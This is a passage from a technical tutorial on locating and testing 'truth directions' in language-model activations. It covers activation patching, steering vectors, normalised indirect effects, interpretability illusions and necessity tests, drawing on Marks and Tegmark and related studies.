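Patching doesn't confirm that the activations store the statement's truth. Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" changes whether the statement is true, but it also changes which city is named and how closely that city is associated with Canada. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a positive result shows only that an activation is involved in processing the difference between the two prompts.

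The direction of copying can also change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from the true run into the false one "denoising". It tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce the new verdict. Copying from the false run into the true one, or "noising", tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the old verdict. Suppose that a model outputs "TRUE" only if the last word and the full stop both carry a certain signal. Denoising either token alone then has no effect, although both matter. If the signal at either token is enough, denoising them one at a time detects both, but noising them one at a time detects neither.

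In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, patching revealed the group of activations at the end of the statement for cities but not for Spanish translations. Yet shifting the activations there had a large effect on the model's true-or-false answers about translations. This may be because patching changes one activation at a time, while shifting changes several at once, so shifting could work where the signal has to be present in more than one place.

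### Does the same place matter in other models?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark had illustrated it with single pairs of prompts, but Du and colleagues averaged over many pairs, including 238 about cities. The two statements in each pair differed only in their subject, as in "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and each came after two true and two false examples.

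Patching had the most influence at the subject, the object and the last token. In a city statement, the object is the country, which is also the last word, so this result agrees with part of group (b). The full stop did not stand out in the same way. However, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before plotting, which would hide a moderate effect.

They also compared each base model with instruct versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the base and instruct models' patching results was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. A researcher who has located the relevant activations in a base model will therefore probably find them in the same place in its instruct version.

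The location is less consistent between model families. Chauhan and colleagues replaced only the activation over the first full stop of a logic puzzle with the one from another puzzle, and checked whether the model answered as if it had read the other puzzle's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the share of such answers jumped from just above 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but was negligible in Gemma. Anyone applying the method to a new model should therefore repeat the patching stage first.

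### How far to shift

The next stage adds to an activation $x$ a vector $v$ that points along the candidate direction. A probe's weights determine the direction of $v$ but not its length, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing the length.

Marks and Tegmark set the length by requiring that

$$p(\mu^- + v) = p(\mu^+),$$

where $p$ is the probe's output and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of true and false statements in its training data. Adding $v$ to the average false statement must give it the same score as the average true one.

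We can solve this for any linear probe. If the weights are $w$, then $v = cw$ for some number $c$. The function $\sigma$ gives equal outputs only for equal scores, so $w \cdot (\mu^- + cw) = w \cdot \mu^+$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

For the mass-mean probe, $w$ is $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, so the fraction equals 1 and the vector to add is the mass-mean direction at its original length.

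For any other probe, $v$ is the part of the mean difference that lies along the probe's weights $w$. Its length is the distance between the two averages multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the mean difference, so it is never longer than the mass-mean shift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mass-mean shift has a length of 2. The whitened direction is 28 degrees away, which gives a shift of length 1.76. At 84 degrees, the length would be only about 0.2. The rule gives every probe the same effect on its own score, even though the activations can change by very different amounts.

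### Where to add the vector

Marks and Tegmark add $v$ to each activation in group (b) when the test statement is false and subtract it when the statement is true. The model then completes its run, and attention heads in later layers can copy the altered information to the end of the prompt.

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They computed the mean difference at layer 14, using the final token of each training statement. They added or subtracted this same vector at the two token positions around the final full stop, in every layer from 8 to 14. Shifting several layers makes sense because attention heads in any of them might copy the information onwards, and a shift at layer 14 alone would come too late for heads in earlier layers.

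The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added after layer 8 is still present after layer 14. Adding $v$ after each layer from 8 to 14 would therefore shift the final activation by about seven times $v$, unless the layers in between counteract the additions. The normalisation sets only the size of each addition, so a large effect on the output would not show that moving a false statement by one average gap is enough to make the model treat it as true.

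The vector comes from layer 14 and may also fail to represent truth in the layers where the intervention begins, such as layer 8. In this model, the directions for cities and negated cities were still perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned only later. However, the residual stream carries the vector forward to layers where it might represent truth.

### The test statements come from another dataset

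Marks and Tegmark tested every direction on Spanish-English translations. The prompt has three lines:

- The first is a false example with its label: "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE".
- The second is a true example with its label: "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. This statement is: TRUE".
- The third is the test statement, followed by "This statement is:" and no label.

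Only the test statement changes from run to run, and only its activations are shifted. The two examples, one for each answer, show the model what kind of answer to give.

The truth directions came from statements about cities or comparisons of numbers, not from translations. The experiment might therefore add a vector computed from sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" while the model processes a statement that "silla" means "neighbor". A direction computed from translations could have worked through a feature specific to them, such as how strongly a Spanish word is associated with an English one. Such a feature cannot come from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark contrast their design with that of Li and colleagues, who did not test their shifts on inputs so different from the training data.

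The context also differs, because the training statements appeared on their own, while each test statement follows two labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues later found that prompts can rotate truth directions, so this difference makes the test somewhat harder.

### The normalised indirect effect

For each test statement, Marks and Tegmark record the probability difference, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). It is close to 1 when the model is confident that the statement is true and close to −1 when it is confident that the statement is false. They then compute four averages:

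- $PD^+$ for true statements without a shift
- $PD^-$ for false statements without a shift
- $PD^+_*$ for true statements after subtracting the vector
- $PD^-_*$ for false statements after adding it

The normalised indirect effect divides the change that the shift causes by the original gap between true and false statements:

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}, \qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}.$$

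Suppose, using invented numbers, the average probability difference is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.0. If adding the vector to the false statements raises their average to 0.45, the effect is $(0.45 + 0.4)/1.0 = 0.85$, which means the shift closed 85% of the gap. If subtracting the vector from the true statements lowers their average to −0.37, the effect in that direction is $(-0.37 - 0.6)/(-1.0) = 0.97$.

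An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing on average, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. A negative value means the shift moved the verdict in the opposite direction from the one intended. An effect of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the shift might have moved every statement halfway or moved half of them completely and left the rest unchanged.

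Dividing by the gap makes models with different levels of confidence comparable, but it also hides those levels. If a weak model's averages were −0.05 and 0.05, a change of 0.1 would count as a full effect. The problem is worse when researchers divide separately for each example. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), a study of how models complete factual sentences, found that this could produce unnatural values above 1 or below −1 when the model gave its prediction a low probability. Marks and Tegmark average first and divide once, so one statement with a tiny gap cannot distort the result.

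A shift can also score well by damaging the model. Suppose a shift disrupts the model in the invented example so badly that "TRUE" and "FALSE" become equally probable after every statement. Both shifted averages are then 0, and the effects are 0.4 and 0.6, although the model no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same problem with differences in log probability, which can rise simply because a patch makes the model less confident in the wrong answer.

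Adding the two effects together helps to detect this. Their sum is

$$1 + \frac{PD^-_* - PD^+_*}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

If the model's average verdict after the shifts is the same for both kinds of statement, the sum is exactly 1, whatever that verdict is. The sum exceeds 1 only if the shifted false statements get a higher average than the shifted true ones, reversing the original order.

### Probabilities and log probabilities

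Marks and Tegmark use the difference in log probabilities to locate the activations and the difference in probabilities to score the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer log probabilities for exploration because each component of a transformer adds to the residual stream, and its contribution to the difference in log probabilities is roughly proportional to what it adds. However, raising a word's score by 2 before the model converts scores into probabilities might increase its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

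Another invented example shows how this affects the normalised indirect effect. Suppose that "TRUE" and "FALSE" share all the probability, and that log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) is −4 for a false statement and 4 for a true one. The table gives the effect of a shift on the false statement, measured both ways:

| Log difference after the shift | Effect measured in log probabilities | Effect measured in probabilities |
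|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a confident model, the probability version therefore understates small shifts and overstates large ones. An effect of 0.90 on the probability scale could correspond to three quarters of the distance on the log scale. This distortion matters little for testing whether the model's answer changes, but it matters more if the score is meant to measure how much of the internal signal a direction captures. Computing both versions takes almost no extra work.

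*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) still uses the probability version, applying the same two formulas to directions that separate metaphorical from literal language. In one of its tests on an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a mass-mean shift closed 23% of the gap one way and 47% the other way.

### Results for the mass-mean direction

The effects that Marks and Tegmark measured for truth were mostly much larger:

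| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In the 13B model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap for false translations and 97% for true ones. Even a direction learned only from "larger than" comparisons closed more than 70% in both cases. In seven of the eight combinations of model and training data, the two percentages add up to between 147% and 182%, so on average the model rated the shifted false statements as more likely to be true than the shifted true ones. Mass-mean directions also usually moved the output further than directions from logistic regression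 or CCS.

Adding negated cities to the training data increased the effect in both models and both directions, as we would expect if close association cancels when the data include negations. The gain was largest for false statements in the 70B model, where the effect rose from 0.58 to 0.81. That is the highest false-to-true effect of any direction tested in that model, which does not fit a remark in the paper's closing discussion that mass-mean probing with this training set performed poorly at 70B.

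In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data lowered the effects instead, from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Their sum fell below 1, so the shifted false statements still scored lower on average than the shifted true ones. This surprised Marks and Tegmark, because the combined training data had made the probe more accurate on translations.

The vector's length may partly explain this. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements is nearly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so averaging them cancels most of the difference and leaves a short vector. A short vector can still classify well, but it makes a weak intervention. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separate along the same direction, so little should cancel, and combining them left the effects almost unchanged.

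If this explanation is right and a shared truth component survives the averaging at full strength, the combined vector should shift activations as far along the truth direction as the "larger than" vector does. The lost effect must then have come from the part that cancelled, which suggests that something other than the shared component was also changing the model's verdict. Repeating the experiment with both vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

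Shifts from true to false worked better than shifts from false to true in all eight combinations. If the model tended to output "FALSE" after any disturbance, that would produce this pattern, since it would help the first kind of shift and hinder the second. The way the score treats confident answers could also contribute.

The two values above 1, both in the 70B model, mean that the model labelled the shifted true statements "FALSE" slightly more confidently than it labelled false ones. In the first invented example, an effect of 1.03 would correspond to a shifted average of −0.43, compared with −0.4 for false statements. This may be because the shift is too large. It could also be because the model mislabels some of the false translations, which pulls their average towards zero, while the shift pushes every true statement towards "FALSE".

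### A reproduction in 2026

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated one of these experiments to demonstrate Murano, an open-source framework for running interpretability studies. They used LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities, and the translations as test statements:

| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
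| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The close match makes it unlikely that a coding error in the original explains the result. The classification results were harder to match. Across 24 accuracies for mass-mean and logistic regression probes, the largest difference from the original was 10.5 percentage points.

The reproduction covers only one training set and one model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test how sensitive the result is to the prompts or the settings. It would be most useful to change the two labelled examples, apply the shift in fewer layers, and vary the length of the vector. If the effect stayed near 0.85 when $v$ was added only once, at one layer, the mass-mean direction would have passed a considerably stricter test.

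## What an intervention shows about whether the model uses the direction

In the 13B model, adding a mass-mean direction to false translations closes up to 85% of the gap between them and true ones. It is natural to conclude that the model uses this direction, meaning that later layers read a statement's position along it and treat the statement as true or false accordingly. But the experiment shows only that adding a certain vector in certain places changes the next word. A conclusion about how the model works when nobody interferes with it needs four further assumptions:

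- The shift changes the model's representation of truth and nothing else that affects the answer.
- The shifted activation is one that the model could have produced by itself.
- The answer changes because the model now judges the statement differently, and not because the shift pushes it towards the word "TRUE".
- The model treats statements in the same way when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict.

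### A direction from text without facts

The "likely" fragments give the best reason to doubt that the shift changes only truth. They contain no factual statements, and probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on them did worse than chance on several true/false datasets. Yet the mass-mean direction from these fragments had a large effect on the model's verdicts about translations:

| Direction from the "likely" fragments | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
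|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the two mass-mean effects add up to 1.24, so the shifts reversed the average order of true and false statements. In the 70B model, three of the four mass-mean truth directions moved false statements toward true slightly less than the "likely" direction did, and the one from cities and negated cities moved them more. The evidence that truth directions have a distinct effect in that model therefore comes mainly from shifting true statements toward false, where all four had effects of at least 0.89, compared with 0.27 for the "likely" direction.

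Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction works because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the translations, but they list its success among the questions they could not answer. The correlation describes the test statements and doesn't show what later layers do with the added vector. It would explain the effect only if the model also treated plausibility as evidence of truth when it labels a translation. That would be a sensible strategy, but the shift would then change the label through a feature other than truth.

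All the published effects come from affirmative translations, where a model can judge truth by plausibility. Negated translations would make a better test, because the plausible ones are usually false. Shifting activations along a truth direction should still make the model treat false statements as true, while shifting them along a plausibility direction should have no effect or the opposite effect.

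The length of the vector may also matter. Suppose that true and false statements are 2 units apart along truth, and that the "likely" vector has a length of 8 and a cosine of 0.2 with truth. Adding it moves an activation 1.6 units along truth, which is 80% of the gap. But if activations have a standard deviation of 1 along truth and 2 along the rest of the vector, the same direction used as a classifier labels only about 54% of statements correctly. The small effects of the logistic regression direction in the 13B model are consistent with this, since the rule for setting lengths never makes its shift longer than the mass-mean one. However, the two vectors also point in different directions, so length may not fully explain the difference in their effects.

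Marks and Tegmark report no control with a random direction. Such a control would add a randomly oriented vector of the same length as the truth vector at the same tokens and layers. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given direction and would hardly move a statement along the truth direction. Any effect it had would show how the verdict responds to disturbance in general. It could show, for example, whether shifts from true to false work better only because a disturbed model tends to output "FALSE".

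A random direction is a weak control, however, because activations vary mostly along a few directions and later layers may largely ignore the others. The "likely" direction is a stronger control because it reflects a property that varies in ordinary text. If a truth direction has a larger effect than a random vector but not than the "likely" direction, the result shows only that the model responds to some meaningful feature.

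### Dormant pathways

Even a shift along the right feature could work through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this can happen with a form of activation patching that copies only the component along one direction from another run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its own input. Given the input $x$, it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The network's output therefore comes entirely from the third value.

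If we run the network on 1 and patch in the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ from a run on 5, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The output changed because the patch used the variation in the disconnected first value to make the dormant second value nonzero, which no input to the network could do. The patch can therefore seem to have found where the network stores its input when it has not.

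Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a text says that Mary and John went to a shop and John then handed someone some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient, partly by tracking which name came first. To find a direction for this information, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They applied DAS to the residual stream and to the hidden values of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected.

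| What they patched | Reduction in the log-odds of the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without most of its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

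Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction within it removed almost half of that confidence. Most of the effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded that such a patch can create a variable rather than reveal one that the model uses.

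Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the third value is the obvious place to look for the signal, but part of that direction is disconnected too, because a change in the third value can cancel a change in the second. If we remove this part and patch what is left, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this test. In their view, activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, and well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

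Wu and colleagues also thought the MLP result was too weak to matter, since the patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. They pointed out that log-odds can fall by a large percentage even when the probability barely changes. If the patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with this effect would together change it.

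The third-value example shows that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in their small network, rotating the hidden values would make the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that this rotation isn't available in a real transformer because it would have to mix separate components. The random-weights result is also hard to explain by what the MLP had learned. So a successful patch is weak evidence that the model uses a direction when the researcher trained that direction to make the patch succeed and patching the whole component has no effect.

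Truth directions are less exposed to this problem because they lie in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and changed 70% of the answers with a residual-stream direction, compared with 4% in the MLP, so both sides agree that the patch works in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues explain that every update to a token position passes through its residual stream, so signals from earlier components cannot bypass the patch at that position. Truth directions are only partly protected, because the experimenter shifts activations at the end of the statement but the model answers at the end of the prompt, where information from other tokens can still reach it.

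### Why a part can move the output more than the whole

The learned residual-stream direction in the name experiment also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain such results in *Whose Effect Is It?* Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in two runs, and let $u$ be the gradient of the output's log-odds, which gives the direction that later layers respond to most. If the response is roughly linear, swapping the whole activation changes the log-odds by $u \cdot \Delta$. Swapping only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes them by

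$$e(d) = (u \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $u \cdot \Delta$. One effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others have a sum of the opposite sign.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 1)$. Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only the part along $\Delta$. Swapping the part along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $u$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping the part perpendicular to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than $\Delta$ because it moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes. If $u$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5 through the dormant pathway.

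The largest possible effect, as a multiple of the whole one, depends on the angle $\alpha$ between $\Delta$ and $u$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\alpha}\right).$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, a single direction can have 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

A method finds a direction with a larger effect than swapping the whole activation if its training rewards larger effects. DAS is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the desired answer. Trained this way and applied just before the output, DAS exceeded the whole-activation effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method and starting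 points but trained DAS to match the whole-activation effect, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3%. Deeper inside six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-activation effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. It also changed the output at 4,300 locations where swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect.

A mean difference is not selected in this way, because researchers compute it from activations without running the intervention. When every pair of runs differs along the same direction, it gives exactly the same effect as swapping whole activations. Across the six models, excluding the task with Mary and John, its effects added up to 0.88 times those of swapping whole activations. A direction halfway between the mean difference and the mean gradient reached 2.11 times the effect of the whole swap without any training. The excess therefore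 depends on where a direction points, and training for a large effect is one way to find a direction that produces it.

In Haufe and colleagues' distinction between patterns and filters, the mass-mean direction $\theta$ is the pattern, and $u$ is roughly the filter that the model's later layers apply. The direction with the largest effect lies between the two.

The same reasoning applies to adding a vector, at least when it is added once. Adding $\theta$ to a false activation changes the log-odds by about $u \cdot \theta$. Replacing false activations with true ones changes the log-odds by an average of $u \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$, which is also $u \cdot \theta$ if later layers respond to every statement in the same way. So when $\theta$ comes from the same kind of statement, adding it once should have about the same average effect as swapping whole activations.

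Marks and Tegmark's experiment differs from this ideal case because their vectors come from other datasets, and repeated additions over several layers could push activations well outside their usual range. Measuring the effect in probabilities can also hide that it is too large, because a probability of "TRUE" that is already near 1 cannot rise much further. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied swaps, so their numbers don't apply to added vectors.

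Their main recommendation, to compare the effect of a direction with that of swapping the whole activation in the same place, still applies. The mismatch between patching and shifting for translations in LLaMA-2-70B resembles the 4,300 suspicious locations, but it could also mean that the signal is spread over several activations. Swapping all the activations in the group at once, from a true translation into a false one, would help distinguish these explanations.

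### A changed judgement or a push towards "TRUE"

The shift could also work by making the word "TRUE" more probable regardless of the statement. Its position is evidence against this, because the shift is applied before the part of the prompt that calls for a label. Marks and Tegmark also computed their directions from activations on statements without any prompt, where nothing in the input would have made "TRUE" a likely upcoming word.

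This evidence doesn't rule out a general direction for agreement, which later layers might turn into "TRUE", "yes" or "correct". The experimenter could test for one by swapping the labels in the prompt's examples, so that true statements are labelled "FALSE" and false ones "TRUE". If the shift makes the model treat a false statement as true, the answer should now move towards "FALSE", but if it directly makes the word "TRUE" more likely, the answer should still move towards "TRUE".

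Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, addressed the problem differently, by shifting one statement and measuring the effect on another. Many of their prompts contain a school science question, one or more premises and a proposed answer. One question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. A premise states that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the last line says either that answering "June" is correct or that it is incorrect. The premises support the right answer and contradict the wrong one.

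They used LLaMA-2-13B and Marks and Tegmark's settings, shifting the activations in layers 8 to 14 at the word "correct" or "incorrect" at the end of each premise and at the full stop after it. They then used a probe with the same direction to estimate, from the model's activations, the probability that the proposed answer was true. When they shifted the premises towards false, this probability fell for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that they contradicted.

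The two kinds of answer moved in opposite ways, which suggests that the model combined the shifted premise with its relation to the answer, as it would if the shift had changed how it treated the premise. A plain push towards "true" or "false" would have moved both kinds the same way. It would also have largely cancelled out of the measurement, because the researchers compared the probe's output for "this answer is correct" with its output for "this answer is incorrect".

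The effect was small, however, with a largest change of about ten percentage points. Deleting the premises lowered a mass-mean probe's average probability for supported answers from 0.86 to 0.50 in the 7B model. The two figures come from different models, but they suggest that the direction carries only part of a premise's influence. Schouten and colleagues describe such directions as one of the causal mediators. The experiment also measured a probe score, not the model's answer. An effect that passes from one statement to another along the same direction is good evidence that the model's computation involves that direction, but the output could still depend mostly on something else.

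Their other results show that the direction responds to more than truth. Premises made of random characters should not matter, but they still changed the probe's output. For a mass-mean probe trained without premises in the 7B model, the change was typically 0.68 times that caused by a real premise. Unrelated premises caused 0.79 times the change. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.51 and 0.61. Some of the apparent change in judgement may therefore be a reaction to having any text before the statement.

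### When nobody asks for a verdict

Marks and Tegmark prompt the model for a label. A model could compute whether a statement is true for this task but not use the result when it continues a story or answers a question. Even the prompts of Schouten and colleagues encourage the model to judge statements, because they call each one "correct" or "incorrect".

Truth directions change with the surrounding text. Poulis and colleagues found that a prompt asking for a judgement can make the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without context in four models and four datasets. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. This may be why vectors from bare statements still work inside Marks and Tegmark's prompt, where the intervention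 extends into the middle layers. But similar directions show only that the model represents truth similarly in both settings, and it might use that representation in just one of them.

Context can also change whether the direction tracks what the model has learned or what the prompt asserts. Schouten and colleagues tested whether a model accepts a premise as stated or relies on its own evaluation of it. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version responded much more strongly than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with what it has learned. If so, a statement could score as true because the user said it.

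*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) still gives a good reason to expect models to use truth without being asked to. True statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that detects whether the first statement in a passage is true can better predict the next one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much detecting truth could help a model predict text. Suppose that half of all passages state only facts, while the other half pair each subject with a random attribute out of 100. After one complete statement and the subject of the next, the model has to predict the second attribute. If it can't tell the two kinds of passage apart, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of 0.505 and each of the others 0.005, for an average loss of 4.28 bits. If it can tell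 them apart, it predicts the correct attribute with certainty in the factual passages and guesses in the random ones, and its average loss falls to 3.32 bits. Detecting truth therefore saves almost one bit on that word, even though the model is only predicting text and hasn't been asked to judge whether anything is true.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that develops a truth direction under these conditions, and they analysed its training in steps. In an early step, the network learns to predict an attribute from its subject. With $N$ subjects, true passages change the weights by an amount proportional to $1/N$, all in favour of the right attribute. False passages contribute only on the order of $1/N^2$, because their attributes are random. The network therefore learns the facts even though some of its data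 is false. In a later step, it is trained to predict the second attribute from everything before it, and the first attribute can now match or contradict the fact the network has stored.

Azaria and Mitchell had a similar idea, but they expected a falsehood to be followed by a correction instead of more falsehoods. In either case, knowing whether a statement is true helps prediction as long as its truth changes what is likely to come next. These arguments show why a truth encoding could arise and be useful, but not that a large model has the same mechanism or that the mass-mean direction is part of it.

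The account suggests a test that doesn't ask the model to judge whether a statement is true. The experimenter would give the model a true statement followed by the start of an unrelated one, such as "The city of Paris is in France. The city of Osaka is in". Shifting the model's representation of the first statement towards false should make "Japan" less probable. If it did, and a shift of the same length along a "likely" direction did not, the result would support the claims that the model encodes truth along this direction and uses it in ordinary text prediction.

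### Adding a direction and removing it

All the shifts described so far test sufficiency, meaning whether changing the position along a direction is enough to change the model's behaviour. Testing necessity instead requires removing the direction and checking whether the model can still distinguish true statements from false ones.

A direction can be sufficient to change the model's answer without being necessary for a correct one. Suppose the log-odds of "TRUE" are $2a + 2b$, where $a$ is the position along the truth direction and $b$ is a second copy of the same information, perhaps over another token. Both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so the log-odds are 4 or −4. Adding 4 to $a$ for a false statement produces the full effect, raising the log-odds from −4 to 4. But setting $a$ to zero for every statement leaves the log-odds at 2 or −2, so the model still labels every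 statement correctly. The shift of 4 is also twice the normal gap in $a$ between true and false statements, so a vector that accumulates over several layers could easily make a partial contribution look complete.

A necessity test has to remove the truth signal without replacing it. Subtracting the vector from true statements replaces the signal for "true" with the signal for "false", so it does not test necessity either.

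The theorem of Belrose and colleagues singles out the mass-mean direction as the one to erase, but it concerns linear probes, not the model's later layers, so it does not show whether the model uses that direction. The theorem holds for any pair of labels, including whether a city's name begins with a vowel. Removing the corresponding mean difference would prevent every linear probe from detecting initial vowels, but this would not show that the model needs initial vowels to judge geography.

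Information that a probe can read may not influence the model's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Konrad and colleagues (2026), who found that a linear probe could detect the moral framing of a text in a model's activations. That information was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the model's moral judgements and had no measurable effect on them. Erasing it would have stopped the probe from detecting the framing without changing the judgements.

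To test whether the direction is necessary for the model's behaviour, the experimenter has to erase it while the model runs and measure the model's answers, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. For truth, the experimenter would measure how much of the original gap in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) between true and false statements remains. The erasure should cover every token and layer that could carry the signal, because attention heads may already have copied it to other tokens and later layers may recompute it.

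If the gap closes, the reason may be that the erasure damaged other features the task requires, as happened when Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech by orthogonal projection. Removing other directions along which activations vary as much, and checking that the model still predicts ordinary text well, would help rule this out. If the gap stays open, the model may still have been using the direction before the erasure. Makelov and colleagues note that some models have normally inactive components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

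## Which directions change the output most

Directions that classify statements about equally well can change a model's output by very different amounts. Marks and Tegmark tested this on Spanish translations by shifting activations along mass-mean, logistic regression and CCS directions, all scaled by the same rule. They compared the directions in 16 cases, covering four true/false training sets, two models, and shifts from false to true and from true to false. The mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of the 16, although the three kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the translations.

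These are the normalised indirect effects of the two main methods, averaged over the four training sets:

| Model and shift | Mass-mean | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 13B, true to false | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 70B, false to true | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 70B, true to false | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The mass-mean direction changes the output most, by a wide margin in the 13B model and a narrow one in the 70B model. With directions learned from cities, shifting false statements toward true had an effect of 0.77 for mass-mean and 0.13 for logistic regression in the 13B model, and 0.58 and 0.55 in the 70B model. Logistic regression had the larger effect in two of the true-to-false comparisons in the 70B model, where every method closed at least 89% of the gap, leaving little room for a difference. Marks and Tegmark also tried CCS on two of the training sets, and its effect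 was usually close to that of logistic regression.

All 16 comparisons use the same translations and only two models, so a count of 14 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced the mass-mean intervention but not the one with logistic regression, so their work does not confirm the gap between the two. However, Li and colleagues had already found that steering LLaMA-7B with the mean difference worked better than steering it with a probe's weights.

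The advantage also appears in three of four comparisons using directions from the "likely" fragments, which contain no factual statements. Part of the explanation should therefore lie in how the two methods choose a direction, regardless of what the labels mean.

### What a linear reader picks up

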